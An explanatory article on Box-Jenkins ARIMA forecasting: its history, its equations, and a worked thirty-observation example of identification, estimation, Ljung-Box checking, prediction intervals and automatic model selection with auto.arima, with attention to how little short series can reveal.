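# Box-Jenkins forecasting: how the method works, what it assumes, and how far to trust it on short series

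## What Box-Jenkins models are and where they came from

The Box-Jenkins method is a procedure for forecasting a series of measurements from its own past. It is named after the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, whose 1970 book *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control* set out a routine for choosing a model, estimating it, checking it and using it to forecast. The models belong to the ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) family. An ARIMA forecast of a shop's sales, for example, uses the shop's earlier sales but not prices or the weather. The forecaster therefore has no other data to collect, but must learn everything from the series itself, which may be short.

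### Series, noise and autocorrelation

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals. Take ten invented readings, say the number of calls to a help desk in ten successive weeks:

50, 53, 54, 51, 48, 46, 47, 50, 52, 49

The ten weekly readings have a mean of 50, and their deviations from it are 0, 3, 4, 1, −2, −4, −3, 0, 2 and −1. Anyone forecasting week eleven has to decide whether the order of the readings contains useful information.

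Autocorrelation measures this by correlating a series with itself some number of steps earlier, called the lag. For a lag of one week, each deviation is multiplied by the one before it, and the sum of the nine products is divided by the sum of the squared deviations. Here the products add up to 32 and the squares to 60, so the autocorrelation is 0.53, which means a busy week tends to follow a busy week. At lag two, the same calculation gives −9/60, or −0.15.

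White noise is a series of uncorrelated random values with mean zero and constant variance. An example is repeated throws of a fair die, with 3.5 subtracted from each. The true autocorrelations of white noise are all zero, but any finite sample will show some nonzero ones by chance.

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. White noise is stationary. A series whose neighbouring values are correlated can also be stationary, provided the correlation is as strong in the tenth year as in the first. A series with a trend is not stationary, because its mean changes. Stationarity is a property of the process that generates the data, so ten readings that hover around 50 are consistent with it but can't establish it.

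### The equations

Box-Jenkins models build a correlated series out of white noise. Write z(t) for the deviation of the series from its mean at time t, and e(t) for the new random shock that arrives at time t. The autoregressive model of order one, AR(1), is

z(t) = φ z(t−1) + e(t)

Each deviation is a fraction φ (phi) of the previous one plus a fresh shock. The series is stationary if φ lies strictly between −1 and 1, and its autocorrelation at lag k is then φ multiplied by itself k times. The moving-average model of order one, MA(1), is

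z(t) = e(t) + θ e(t−1)

Here the present shock counts in full, the last shock counts with weight θ (theta), and older shocks do not count at all. The autocorrelation at lag one is θ/(1 + θ²), which can never exceed 0.5, and it is zero at every longer lag. Combining p terms of the first kind with q of the second gives the ARMA(p,q) model:

z(t) = φ1 z(t−1) + … + φp z(t−p) + e(t) + θ1 e(t−1) + … + θq e(t−q)

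Some texts, including *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1997), put minus signs in front of the θ terms. This flips the signs of those coefficients but doesn't change the model.

The remaining letter, the I for "integrated", deals with series that have no fixed level. Differencing replaces each value by its change from the previous value, so that the help-desk series becomes 3, 1, −3, −3, −2, 1, 3, 2, −3. An ARIMA(p,d,q) model is an ARMA(p,q) model of the series after d rounds of differencing. With L standing for "the value one step earlier", Fuleky, in *A Brief History of Time Series Econometrics*, writes the whole family in one line:

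φ(L) (1 − L)^d y(t) = c + θ(L) e(t)

Here y(t) is the original series, c is a constant, φ(L) contains the autoregressive terms, and θ(L) contains the moving-average terms. When d is zero, this is the ARMA equation again, with the mean absorbed into c.

The easiest way to see how the models differ is to follow a single shock of 10 units, with no further shocks after it:

| Model | At once | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
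|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| MA(1), θ = 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARMA(1,1), φ = 0.6, θ = 0.3 | 10 | 9 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| ARIMA(0,1,0) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the AR(1) model, the effect of a shock fades by the same proportion at every step. In the MA(1) model, it disappears after one step. In the mixed model, it changes by a different proportion at the first step and then fades as in the AR(1) model. In the ARIMA(0,1,0) model, also called a random walk, it never fades, and the series has no level to return to.

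The first row also shows that an AR(1) model can be written as an infinite moving average. Its present value is the present shock, plus 0.6 of the last one, plus 0.36 of the one before that, and so on. Because one coefficient determines all these weights, a model with very few terms can describe long-lasting dependence.

### Three simple rivals and three measures of error

A forecast from any of these models deserves attention only if it improves on something simpler. The mean forecast is the average of all past values, which for the help desk is 50. The naive forecast is the last observed value, 49. Exponential smoothing falls between them. It keeps a running level and updates it with each new reading:

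new level = α × latest reading + (1 − α) × old level

With α at 0.5, the latest reading gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. If the level starts at the first reading, it ends at 49.7. Each of the three methods forecasts the same value for every future week.

The mean forecast, the naive forecast and exponential smoothing are all ARIMA models with the order chosen in advance. The mean forecast comes from ARIMA(0,0,0), a constant plus white noise, and the naive forecast comes from the random walk. Exponential smoothing, which Makridakis and Hibon also describe as a special case of the family, corresponds to ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ equal to α − 1. Comparing Box-Jenkins with these simpler methods therefore tests whether choosing the model and estimating its coefficients from the data improves accuracy more than errors in those choices and estimates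 reduce it.

Suppose the next three weeks bring 51, 53 and 50 calls. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared forecast errors. Squaring gives large misses heavy weight. It also puts MSE in squared units, so averaging it over series measured in different units makes no sense. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides the size of each error by the actual value and averages the results. This allows comparison between series, but MAPE becomes extremely large when actual values are close to zero.

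Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) avoids both problems. It divides the average size of the forecast errors by the average size of the naive forecast's one-step errors within the observed data, here 21/9, or 2.33 calls. Hyndman and Koehler proposed it in 2006 as a measure for general use, according to *Further reading*, a page in OTexts' online forecasting textbook. For seasonal data, the denominator often uses errors from the seasonal naive forecast. *Low-hanging fruit* explains that this method uses last January's value as the forecast for next January.

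| Forecast | MSE | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (50) | 3.33 | 2.5% | 0.57 |
| Exponential smoothing (49.7) | 4.27 | 3.2% | 0.71 |
| Naive (49) | 7.00 | 4.5% | 1.00 |

Three weeks are too few to judge the methods. On a stationary series, a forecast can also have a MASE below 1, as shown in the last column, without exploiting any pattern in the data. Normally distributed white noise has no pattern to exploit, but its successive values differ from each other by about 1.41 times as much, on average, as they differ from their mean, so the mean forecast has a MASE of about 0.71. On such series, the mean forecast's MASE is a better benchmark than 1.

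### From sunspots to a theorem

The ten help-desk readings look like a cycle, rising to 54, falling to 46, and rising again to 52. Early twentieth-century economists saw similar waves in business activity and disagreed about whether they had a regular cause. In 1927 the statistician Udny Yule fitted a low-order autoregression to sunspot counts and showed that present values depend statistically on past ones. (Makridakis and Hibon date the model to 1926, but Fuleky gives that as the year of Yule's paper on "nonsense correlations" between unrelated series that both drift.) Eugen Slutsky showed that a moving average of random shocks can produce smooth oscillations much like business cycles. Diebold (1997), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, says their shared insight was that a dynamic system can turn random inputs into correlated outputs. An apparent cycle can therefore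 arise without a periodic cause, and a forecaster who extrapolates it as if it had one may be badly wrong.

Herman Wold supplied the general result in 1938. Take any stationary series with mean zero. Wold proved that it is the sum of two parts. One part is perfectly predictable from the infinite past, like a wave of fixed frequency. The other is an infinite moving average of uncorrelated shocks:

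e(t) + ψ1 e(t−1) + ψ2 e(t−2) + …

The weights ψ (psi) are fixed numbers. For an AR(1) model, they are φ, φ², φ³ and so on. Norbert Wiener and Andrei Kolmogorov then derived the formulas for the best linear forecasts from such a process. Diebold concludes that the models of Slutsky and Yule are "the only game in town".

Wold's theorem guarantees less than a forecaster might assume. It covers only stationary series. It gives infinitely many weights, which a short ARMA model with two or three coefficients may approximate well or poorly. It describes the process itself, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the weights from thirty observations. It also doesn't imply that much of a series can be predicted, because white noise satisfies the theorem with every ψ weight on past shocks equal to zero.

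Wold's result guarantees a linear description of the series with uncorrelated shocks, but those shocks may still depend on one another, so the description can leave out information from the past that would improve forecasts. Suppose each value is a new independent shock plus half the product of the two previous shocks. All the autocorrelations are zero, so the series is white noise in Wold's representation, and the best ARMA forecast is the mean. A forecaster who knew the rule and the past shocks could do better.

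### The 1970 book and the contest with large models

For three decades the theory had little practical use, because estimating the coefficients of a mixed model takes repeated numerical search. According to Makridakis and Hibon, this changed in the mid-1960s, when computers able to do the work became affordable. Analysts still needed a procedure for building the models, and Box and Jenkins provided one in their book. It explained how to make a series stationary by differencing and transformation, and how to read p and q from the autocorrelations and the partial autocorrelations (the correlation at a given lag after removing the effect of shorter lags). Box and Jenkins also provided computer programs and required a check that the residuals, the gaps between the observed values and the model's one-step forecasts, looked like white noise. Diebold writes that forecasters before them usually modeled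 a trend as a straight line in time, whereas Box and Jenkins let it arise from the accumulation of random shocks.

Economists noticed Box-Jenkins models because the established alternative, the large econometric model, took a great deal of work and did not clearly forecast better. Large econometric models described the economy through systems of equations for consumption, investment, prices and interest rates. Staff of the US Federal Reserve and academics under Franco Modigliani and Albert Ando worked on one of them, the FRB-MIT-Penn model, from 1966 to 1970. Merging two versions and re-estimating the equations could take two to three months, according to *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019). *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson, 1972) tested that model, and Diebold calls it a classic among the studies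 in which simple statistical extrapolation often forecast as well as the large models.

Cooper (1972) made the fullest early comparison of econometric models with plain autoregressions, in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*. Cooper re-estimated seven econometric models on the same 48 quarters, 1949 to 1960, and compared their mean squared errors over the next twenty quarters with those of autoregressions using up to eight past values. The autoregressions had the smallest error for 18 of the 33 variables or groups of variables in Cooper's summary, even though the econometric models were given the true values of their outside variables. These autoregressions were not full Box-Jenkins models. Cooper calls them "naive" because they contain no economics, not because they repeat the last value.

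Stephen Goldfeld, whose own model was among the seven, objected that Cooper had forecast only one quarter ahead, where autoregressions do best. In figures he cited for real gross national product, the average error of a second-order autoregression grew from $3.60 billion one quarter ahead to $14.43 billion six quarters ahead, while that of the US Office of Business Economics model grew only from $2.35 billion to $5.82 billion. Goldfeld also complained that no competent user would re-estimate these models mechanically, as Cooper had. Both objections have force, and the first matters for any ARIMA forecast, because the last few values usually become less useful for prediction the further ahead the forecast goes.

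Armstrong (1978), in *Forecasting with Econometric Methods*, collected the published comparisons. Of 21 experts who answered a survey, 95% believed that econometric methods gave more accurate short-term forecasts, but the published comparisons did not support this. In eight studies that gave the econometric models information from after the forecast date, extrapolation did better in six, though none of the eight reported a statistically significant difference. Ten comparisons of genuine forecasts tested econometric models against extrapolation, and the econometric models did better in four, equally well in two and worse in four. It is therefore safer to say that extrapolation matched econometric models than that it beat them, which was still remarkable for methods that used no economics. Box-Jenkins remained popular until later competitions compared it with simpler methods.

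The early successes provide almost no evidence about how well Box-Jenkins models forecast short stationary series. Most of the economic variables in these studies grew over time, and the past mean is a very poor forecast for a growing series. It is a reasonable forecast for a series that stays around a fixed level, and an ARIMA model can improve on it only by using autocorrelation, which the analyst must first estimate. That is hard to do reliably with few values, as the help-desk readings show. Their autocorrelation at lag one was 0.53, which looks substantial, but by the usual rule of thumb about 95% of such estimates from ten values of white noise fall between −0.62 and 0.62. With forty values the range is still −0.31 to 0.31.

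## The four steps, worked on a series of thirty observations

Box and Jenkins built models in three steps, identification, estimation and checking, which the analyst repeats if the model fails the check. *Stochastic Model Building*, part of a later edition of their book, presents these steps as usually the best way to relate an ARIMA model to data. The fourth step is to forecast with a model that has passed the check.

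An invented series of thirty weekly readings illustrates each step. The readings vary around a mean of 50, without trend or seasonality. The autocorrelation is 0.45 at lag one and 0.15 at lag two. The first reading is 47 and the last is 56. The squared deviations from the mean sum to 602, so the variance is about 20 and the standard deviation about 4.5. Two models are plausible, and either one leaves residuals with a standard deviation of about 4.

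### Identification

Identification means choosing p, d and q, and the analyst starts with d. Differencing helps when the level of a series wanders, but this one stays near 50. Differencing would also make the series slightly more variable. The variance of the week-to-week changes is about 2(1 − r(1)) times the variance of the readings, where r(1) is the lag-one autocorrelation, and here that factor is 1.1. The lag-one autocorrelation would fall from 0.45 to about −0.23. Nau (2014), in *Introduction to ARIMA models*, treats a very strong negative value as a sign of one difference too many. A value of −0.23 is not extreme, but the series shows no need for differencing, so the analyst keeps d at zero.

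To choose p and q, the analyst computes two sets of correlations. With z(t) again standing for the deviation from the mean, the sample autocorrelation at lag k is

r(k) = [z(k+1) z(1) + z(k+2) z(2) + … + z(n) z(n−k)] / [z(1)² + z(2)² + … + z(n)²]

For the partial autocorrelation at lag k, which leaves out the effect of shorter lags, Nau gives a practical definition: regress the series on its last k values, and take the coefficient of the oldest one. At lag one there are no shorter lags, so the partial autocorrelation is simply r(1), or 0.45. At lag two it is

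[r(2) − r(1)²] / [1 − r(1)²] = (0.15 − 0.2025) / (1 − 0.2025) = −0.07

The numerator removes the correlation that readings two weeks apart share through the week between them. If each week depended only on the week before, those readings would still have a correlation of 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. The observed 0.15 is close to that, so almost no correlation is left to attribute to a direct link across two weeks.

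Next, the analyst compares the estimates with the rule-of-thumb band for white noise, ±2/√n, which is ±0.37 for thirty observations. The lag-one value of 0.45 falls outside the band, and both lag-two values fall well inside it.

Jaggia (2010), in *Forecasting with ARMA Models*, tabulates the patterns that point to each kind of model:

| Model | Autocorrelations | Partial autocorrelations |
|---|---|---|
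| White noise | Zero at every lag | Zero at every lag |
| AR(p) | Fade towards zero | Zero after lag p |
| MA(q) | Zero after lag q | Fade towards zero |
| ARMA(p,q) | Fade towards zero | Fade towards zero |

The cut-offs follow from the equations. In an AR(p) model, older values don't help predict the next one once the last p are known, so the partial autocorrelations are zero beyond lag p. In an MA(q) model, two values more than q steps apart share no shocks, so the autocorrelations are zero beyond lag q.

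Here the trouble starts, because in the example both sets of correlations seem to stop after lag one. If the analyst regards the partial autocorrelations as cutting off and the autocorrelations as fading, the model is AR(1) with φ = 0.45. If it is the autocorrelations that cut off, the model is MA(1), and its coefficient has to satisfy

θ / (1 + θ²) = 0.45

This quadratic has two solutions, 0.63 and 1.60. *Forecasting with Box-Jenkins Models*, a set of lecture notes, uses 0.63, the one smaller than 1 in size. The analyst can recover the shocks from past readings only with that solution, because the influence of the unknown starting shock then dies away.

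The two models have the same lag-one autocorrelation and differ at lag two:

| | Autocorrelation at lag 2 | Partial autocorrelation at lag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |
| MA(1), θ = 0.63 | 0 | −0.25 |
| The thirty readings | 0.15 | −0.07 |

The readings are closer to the AR(1) model in both columns, but not by enough to rule out MA(1). The largest gap between the readings and the MA(1) model is 0.19, which is ordinary because the standard error of each estimate is about 1/√30, or 0.18. Every lag-two value in the table lies inside the ±0.37 band, so even estimates equal to the true values could not be told from zero by this rule. The MA(1) model's −0.25 would reach the edge of the band only with about 62 observations, and even then around half of all samples would give an estimate inside it.

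Analysts break such ties with rules of thumb. Nau suggests AR terms for a series with positive autocorrelation at lag one and MA terms for one with negative autocorrelation, and adds that a model rarely needs both. By this rule, we would choose an AR(1) model for the example. The rule often works on real data, but it is not evidence about these thirty readings. Simulation experiments have measured how often analysts and software choose the right model.

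### Estimation

The analyst now estimates the coefficients. For an AR(1) model with the mean held at 50, the only one to estimate is φ. Three standard methods for doing this differ mainly in how they use the ends of the series.

The Yule-Walker method chooses coefficients that make the model's autocorrelations match those of the sample. For an AR(1) model this gives φ = r(1) = 0.45. An AR(2) model takes two equations:

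r(1) = φ1 + φ2 r(1)

r(2) = φ1 r(1) + φ2

Substituting 0.45 and 0.15 on the left gives φ1 = 0.48 and φ2 = −0.07. The second coefficient is again the lag-two partial autocorrelation, by Nau's definition.

The numerator of r(1) contains 29 products and the denominator contains 30 squares, so the method pulls the estimate of φ slightly towards zero, as if the series had been exactly at its mean before the first week and after the last. The effect would be negligible in a series of a thousand values.

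Least squares minimises the sum of the squared one-step errors, z(t) − φ z(t−1). The first reading has no predecessor, so it serves only to predict the second. The last reading has no successor, so its square drops out of the denominator:

φ = 271 / (602 − 36) = 0.48

Here 271 is the sum of the 29 products, and 36 is the square of the last deviation, 6.

Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients under which the observed data would have been most probable, usually on the assumption that the shocks follow a normal distribution. For an AR(1) model with shock variance σ², the quantity to maximise is, apart from a constant,

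log L = −(n/2) log σ² + ½ log(1 − φ²) − S / (2σ²)

S = (1 − φ²) z(1)² + [z(2) − φ z(1)]² + … + [z(n) − φ z(n−1)]²

The terms in square brackets are the same squared errors that least squares uses. The two terms containing 1 − φ² come from the first reading, which maximum likelihood treats as a draw from the model's long-run distribution, with variance σ²/(1 − φ²). This gives maximum likelihood some information about φ from a reading that least squares uses only as a predictor. With a first reading of 47, the estimate of φ is 0.47.

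The three estimates are 0.45, 0.48 and 0.47. The standard error of φ is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n), or 0.16. That is about five times the largest difference between the estimates. Using 0.48 instead of 0.45 would move next week's forecast from 52.7 to 52.9. For a simple autoregression, the choice of estimation method matters far less than the shortness of the series. The rest of the example keeps φ at 0.45.

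Moving-average terms are harder to estimate. Matching r(1), as above, gives an unstable answer when r(1) is near its upper limit of 0.5. An autocorrelation of 0.40 would have given θ = 0.50, and one of 0.49 would have given 0.82. Above 0.5 the equation has no solution, and a short series can easily produce such a value by chance.

Least squares and maximum likelihood avoid this, but they need the shocks, which nobody observes. Given a trial value of θ, the computer works them out in order:

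e(t) = z(t) − θ e(t−1)

The first calculation needs e(0), the shock from before the series began. Conditional least squares sets it to zero. Any error in that guess shrinks to 0.63 of its size each week, so about 10% of it remains after five weeks and 1% after ten, a third of the way through the example series. Wheeler and Ionides (2023), in *Likelihood Based Inference for ARMA Models*, find the conditional method's neglect of the first few errors "particularly concerning" when the series is short. Some programs estimate the missing starting values by forecasting backwards from the data, which Nau calls backforecasting. Exact maximum likelihood instead allows for uncertainty about the starting values, usually with the Kalman filter, which updates the distribution of the unobserved quantities with each new reading.

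According to SAS's *The ARIMA Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics package, maximum likelihood takes more computing time than conditional least squares but may be preferable in some cases. On thirty observations the extra time is trivial, and maximum likelihood treats the first readings exactly, which is a good reason to use it. The two methods give very similar estimates for most ARIMA models, according to the textbook section *Estimation and order selection*.

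However, software can fail to find the maximum, because the likelihood of an ARMA model often has several peaks. The standard functions in R and Python start from the conditional least-squares estimate and climb from there, which may lead to a lower peak. To test how often this happens, Wheeler and Ionides simulated 36,000 series of 50 to 1,000 values from models with p and q between 1 and 3, and fitted each series with a model of the correct order. Restarting the search from many random points found a higher likelihood in 20.8% of cases. For the largest models and the shortest series (p = q = 3 and n = 50), the figure was 55.1%.

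These conditions were favourable because the shocks were normal and the order was known. But every model in the experiment mixed AR and MA terms, so the failure rates do not apply to a plain AR(1). The remedy is quick, averaging 0.6 seconds per fit. It also prevents an error in comparing models. Default software sometimes reports a lower maximum likelihood for a larger model than for a smaller one it contains, which is impossible.

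Mixed models can also be redundant. In an ARMA(1,1) model with φ = 0.5 and θ = −0.5, the two terms cancel and leave white noise, as they do whenever θ = −φ. Near such combinations, many different pairs of coefficients fit almost equally well, and thirty observations are too few to distinguish between them. An analyst with a short series therefore has a practical reason to begin with one coefficient.

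### Checking

If a model has captured the autocorrelation in a series, its residuals should look like white noise. This check is meaningful only if the estimation is sound. *Model Estimation*, a chapter of Box and Jenkins's book, repeats R. A. Fisher's warning that a bad fit may come from inefficient estimation rather than the wrong form of model.

Suppose that the AR(1) model leaves residuals with autocorrelations of 0.05, −0.10, 0.12, 0.08 and −0.15 at lags one to five. Each is inside the ±0.37 band. Several moderate values could still be suspicious together, so statisticians combine them in a single "portmanteau" statistic. Box and David Pierce proposed the original version in 1970:

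Q = n × [r(1)² + r(2)² + … + r(m)²]

Here m is the number of lags and the r's are now residual autocorrelations. If the model is right and the series is long, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m − p − q degrees of freedom. The subtraction is necessary because estimating p + q coefficients pushes the residual autocorrelations towards zero. In the example, the squared autocorrelations add up to 0.0558, so Q is 1.67.

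The Box-Pierce statistic turned out to be too small on series of ordinary length. Its formula assumes that each autocorrelation of white noise has variance 1/n. The exact variance, which Dufour (2008) sets out in notes on model validation, is (n − k) / (n(n + 2)). At lag five of a thirty-value series, this is 0.026, not 0.033. The sum defining r(k) has only n − k products, so autocorrelations at longer lags vary less. Dividing each squared autocorrelation by its own variance gives the statistic that Greta Ljung and Box recommended instead:

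Q = n(n + 2) × [r(1)²/(n − 1) + r(2)²/(n − 2) + … + r(m)²/(n − m)]

For the example,

Q = 30 × 32 × [0.0025/29 + 0.0100/28 + 0.0144/27 + 0.0064/26 + 0.0225/25] = 2.04

Five lags minus one estimated coefficient leaves four degrees of freedom, so the 5% critical value is 9.49. A correct model would produce a Q at least as large as the one observed about 73% of the time, so the AR(1) model passes the test easily.

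Ljung and Box (1977), in *On a Measure of Lack of Fit in Time Series Models*, tested both statistics on 4,000 simulated AR(1) series with φ = 0.5, fitting the correct model each time. A test at the 5% level should reject 5% of them. The actual rates were:

| n | Lags | Box-Pierce | Ljung-Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 20 | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 20 | 2.5% | 5.8% |
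| 200 | 10 | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 20 | 3.5% | 5.4% |

The Box-Pierce test rejected good models too rarely, most of all when n was small and the number of lags large, so it would also miss more bad ones. Davies, Triggs and Newbold had objected that the new statistic varies more than a chi-square variable should. Ljung and Box agreed, but found the excess smaller than their critics' formula implied. For fifty values and twenty lags, the formula gave a variance of 58.8 and the simulation gave 46.8, against a chi-square value of 38. The table suggests that correcting the average was worth the extra variance. The rejection rates also stayed close to 5% when the shocks were not normal.

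A test can reject correct models at the right rate and still detect few wrong ones. Ljung and Box also simulated series of 100 values from AR(2) models and fitted an AR(1) model to each. When the missing second coefficient was −0.21, the Ljung-Box test detected the misfit in 28.9% of cases with ten lags and 23.7% with thirty. Adding the second coefficient and testing whether it differed from zero detected it in 59.7%. Box and Jenkins called this method overfitting, and it is more powerful because it tests for one particular fault. Both methods would detect the misfit less often with thirty observations.

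If only the lag-two residual autocorrelation were nonzero, it would have to exceed 0.53 for the five-lag test to reject the model. That is larger than the autocorrelation that led the analyst to fit a model. The MA(1) model would very probably pass too. A Q of 2.04 therefore means only that the thirty readings contain no strong evidence against AR(1).

Jaggia's own data show the same problem on a much longer series. From 264 monthly interest rates on US Treasury bills, Jaggia identified three models, based on the differences of the rates, of their logarithms and of their square roots. All three passed the Ljung-Box test at 6, 12 and 18 lags. Jaggia then compared them by two scores for in-sample fit and by two kinds of forecast over the following 24 months, and each model came first on at least one of the four measures.

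The degrees of freedom and the number of lags can both change the test's result. An analyst who forgot to subtract the estimated coefficient from the degrees of freedom in the example would use a critical value of 11.07 instead of the correct 9.49. Jaggia found this mistake throughout a forecasting textbook by Francis Diebold, and concluded that the model chosen in one of its chapters should have failed the test. Jaggia calls the number of lags "somewhat ad hoc". Grigoletto and Lisi (2026), in *Portmanteau Goodness-of-Fit Tests in the Presence of Simple, Mixed, and Multiple Seasonal…*, cite 1986 work by Ljung showing that a small number works better.

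Statisticians have since proposed many other tests. Monti's 1994 test uses partial autocorrelations instead of autocorrelations, and is better at detecting when a model has too few MA terms. Most of the others rely on more complicated approximations, which Grigoletto and Lisi warn can be poor in finite samples unless the analyst calibrates the test by simulation. For a short series, the Ljung-Box test with a few lags is still a sensible default, though passing it does not prove that the model is adequate.

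### Forecasting

To forecast with an AR(1) model, the analyst runs its equation forward and sets all future shocks to zero, their expected value. Next week's expected deviation is φ times this week's, the following week's is φ times that, and so on. The forecast h weeks ahead is

mean + φ^h × (last reading − mean)

The last reading is 6 above the mean of 50, so the forecasts are 50 + 0.45 × 6 = 52.7, then 51.2, then 50.5. Later forecasts keep moving toward 50 without crossing it.

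The MA(1) forecast depends on the last shock and not directly on the last reading. If the last residual is 4, next week's forecast is 50 + 0.63 × 4 = 52.5. From the second week on, the forecast is exactly 50, because the shocks that will affect those weeks have not happened yet.

The same reasoning gives the width of a prediction interval. The error of a forecast h steps ahead consists of the shocks that arrive in the meantime, each multiplied by its ψ weight from Wold's representation. Hitchcock, in *Forecasting and Time Series*, gives the variance of that error for any ARIMA model with known coefficients. If the shocks are normal, the 95% interval is

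forecast ± 1.96 σ √(1 + ψ1² + ψ2² + … + ψ(h−1)²)

For the AR(1) model the weights are 0.45, 0.20, 0.09 and so on. The MA(1) model has one weight of 0.63 and zeros after it. With σ = 4, the results are:

| Weeks ahead | AR(1) forecast | 95% interval | MA(1) forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.7 | 44.9 to 60.5 | 52.5 | 44.7 to 60.3 |
| 2 | 51.2 | 42.6 to 59.8 | 50.0 | 40.7 to 59.3 |
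| 3 | 50.5 | 41.8 to 59.3 | 50.0 | 40.7 to 59.3 |
| Far ahead | 50.0 | 41.2 to 58.8 | 50.0 | 40.7 to 59.3 |

The doubt about which model is right matters little here, because the forecasts differ by at most 1.2, in the second week, when the interval extends more than 8 units to each side. Neither model differs much from the plain mean forecast either, which would be 50 every week with an interval of about ±8.8. The AR(1) model narrows the interval to ±7.8 for next week and ±8.6 for the week after, and almost all of the advantage is gone by the third week.

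A wrong choice of d would do more damage. If the analyst had differenced the series and added no AR or MA terms, the model would be a random walk, whose ψ weights all equal 1. It would forecast 56 for every future week, with an interval of ±9.2 for next week and ±18.4 for four weeks ahead. The interval would widen without limit at longer horizons.

The interval formula uses the estimates of the mean, φ and σ as if they were the true values. Hitchcock notes that this has little effect in large samples. In small samples, it is one reason the standard intervals are too narrow.

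### Automatic ARIMA

An analyst could work through these steps for one series in an afternoon, but a business may need monthly forecasts for a thousand products and have nobody trained to make them. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) presents an algorithm for this situation, available in R as the function auto.arima. The algorithm chooses d with a statistical test and p and q with a numerical score, so nobody has to read correlation patterns.

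The algorithm chooses d with the KPSS test, named after the initials of its four inventors. The test's null hypothesis is that the series is stationary. If the test rejects this, the algorithm differences the series and tests again, until the result is not significant. In its simplest form, the statistic is the sum of the squared running totals of the deviations from the mean, divided by n² times the variance. A series that wanders stays on one side of its mean for long periods, so its running total moves far from zero. For the ten help-desk readings of the previous section, the squared totals add up to 165 and the variance is 6, which gives 165/600, or 0.28. This is below the 5% critical value of 0.46, so the algorithm would not difference that series. Practical versions adjust the variance for autocorrelation.

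Hyndman and Khandakar chose this test because the better-known alternatives, such as the Dickey-Fuller test, start from the opposite hypothesis, that the series needs differencing. A short series rarely gives strong evidence against any hypothesis, so the starting assumption often decides the outcome. Starting from stationarity leads to fewer differences, which they wanted because unnecessary differencing harms forecasts and widens the intervals. They acknowledge that the econometrician David Hendry took the contrary view. Their choice is safer for series that are stationary, though the test will still wrongly indicate differencing for some of them.

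With d settled, the algorithm compares models by an information criterion. The 2008 version used Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each coefficient to a measure of misfit. Later versions use the corrected form, AICc, by default, according to the textbook section *ARIMA modelling in R*. Let K be the number of estimated quantities: p + q, plus one for the constant if there is one, plus one for the variance of the shocks. Then

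AIC = −2 log L + 2K

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1) / (n − K − 1)

Here L is the maximised likelihood, and the method selects the model with the lowest score. (Hyndman and Khandakar's AIC formula does not count the variance as a parameter, which lowers every score by 2 but does not change the ranking.) The AICc correction is negligible for long series. With thirty observations, it adds 0.9 for an AR(1) model with a constant, 3.7 for an ARMA(2,2) model, and 18.4 for an ARMA(5,5) model, whose AIC penalty is 24 before the correction.

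The differencing order d needs a separate test because AIC values for different d are not comparable. Differencing changes the data used to calculate the likelihood.

For the example series, n times the logarithm of the residual variance approximates −2 log L well, apart from a constant shared by all the models. The coefficients of the AR(2) and ARMA(1,1) models in the table reproduce both sample autocorrelations exactly.

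| Model | Residual variance | Misfit | Penalty | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 20.1 | 90.0 | 4.4 | 94.4 |
| AR(1) | 16.0 | 83.2 | 6.9 | 90.1 |
| MA(1) | 16.0 | 83.2 | 6.9 | 90.1 |
| AR(2) | 15.9 | 83.1 | 9.6 | 92.7 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 15.9 | 83.1 | 9.6 | 92.7 |

The second coefficient improves the fit by about 0.1 but adds a penalty of 2.7, so the larger models score worse. AR(1) and MA(1) tie, as they did when the analyst looked at the correlations. On real data their scores would differ in some decimal place, and the software would report one model as the best without showing how close the scores were.

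AICc is also more lenient than the ±2/√n band. With thirty observations, AR(1) scores better than the mean alone when the lag-one autocorrelation is beyond about ±0.28, while the band's limits are ±0.37. Automatic software will therefore find autocorrelation in some short series that a cautious analyst would forecast with the mean.

Scoring every possible model takes time. Even for seasonal data with modest limits on the orders, Hyndman and Khandakar counted 480 candidates, so their algorithm searches step by step. For a series without seasonality, it works like this:

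1. Fit four models: ARIMA(2,d,2), ARIMA(0,d,0), ARIMA(1,d,0) and ARIMA(0,d,1), each with a constant if d is 0 or 1. Keep the one with the lowest score.
2. Try its neighbours: change p or q by one, change both by one, or add or drop the constant.
3. Move to any neighbour with a lower score and repeat. Stop when no neighbour is better.

By default, p and q can each be at most 5. The algorithm rejects any model whose coefficients come very close to the limits of stationarity or invertibility, and any model that causes errors during estimation, on the grounds that a model that is hard to fit is probably a bad one. It always returns an answer, because one of the four starting models has no AR or MA terms and cannot fail these checks.

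In the example, the search would fit the four starting models and keep AR(1) or MA(1). ARIMA(2,0,2) would have to reduce the residual variance from 16 to 12 to be chosen on AICc, or to 13.1 on plain AIC. If the search kept AR(1), it would then try AR(2), ARMA(1,1) and the other neighbouring models, find nothing better, and stop after fitting a small fraction of the permitted models.

Such a search can miss the best score if every path to it leads through worse models. The notes in *R/newarima2.R*, the source code of auto.arima, say that the default settings are meant for rapid work on many series, and recommend that anyone with a single series and some time turn off the stepwise search and the approximations. According to R Documentation's *ARIMA*, a newer R function also searches step by step, uses AICc by default, and limits the total number of AR and MA terms to six. A full search is quick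 on thirty observations and will find the lowest AICc, but with so little data the model with the lowest AICc may be the wrong one.

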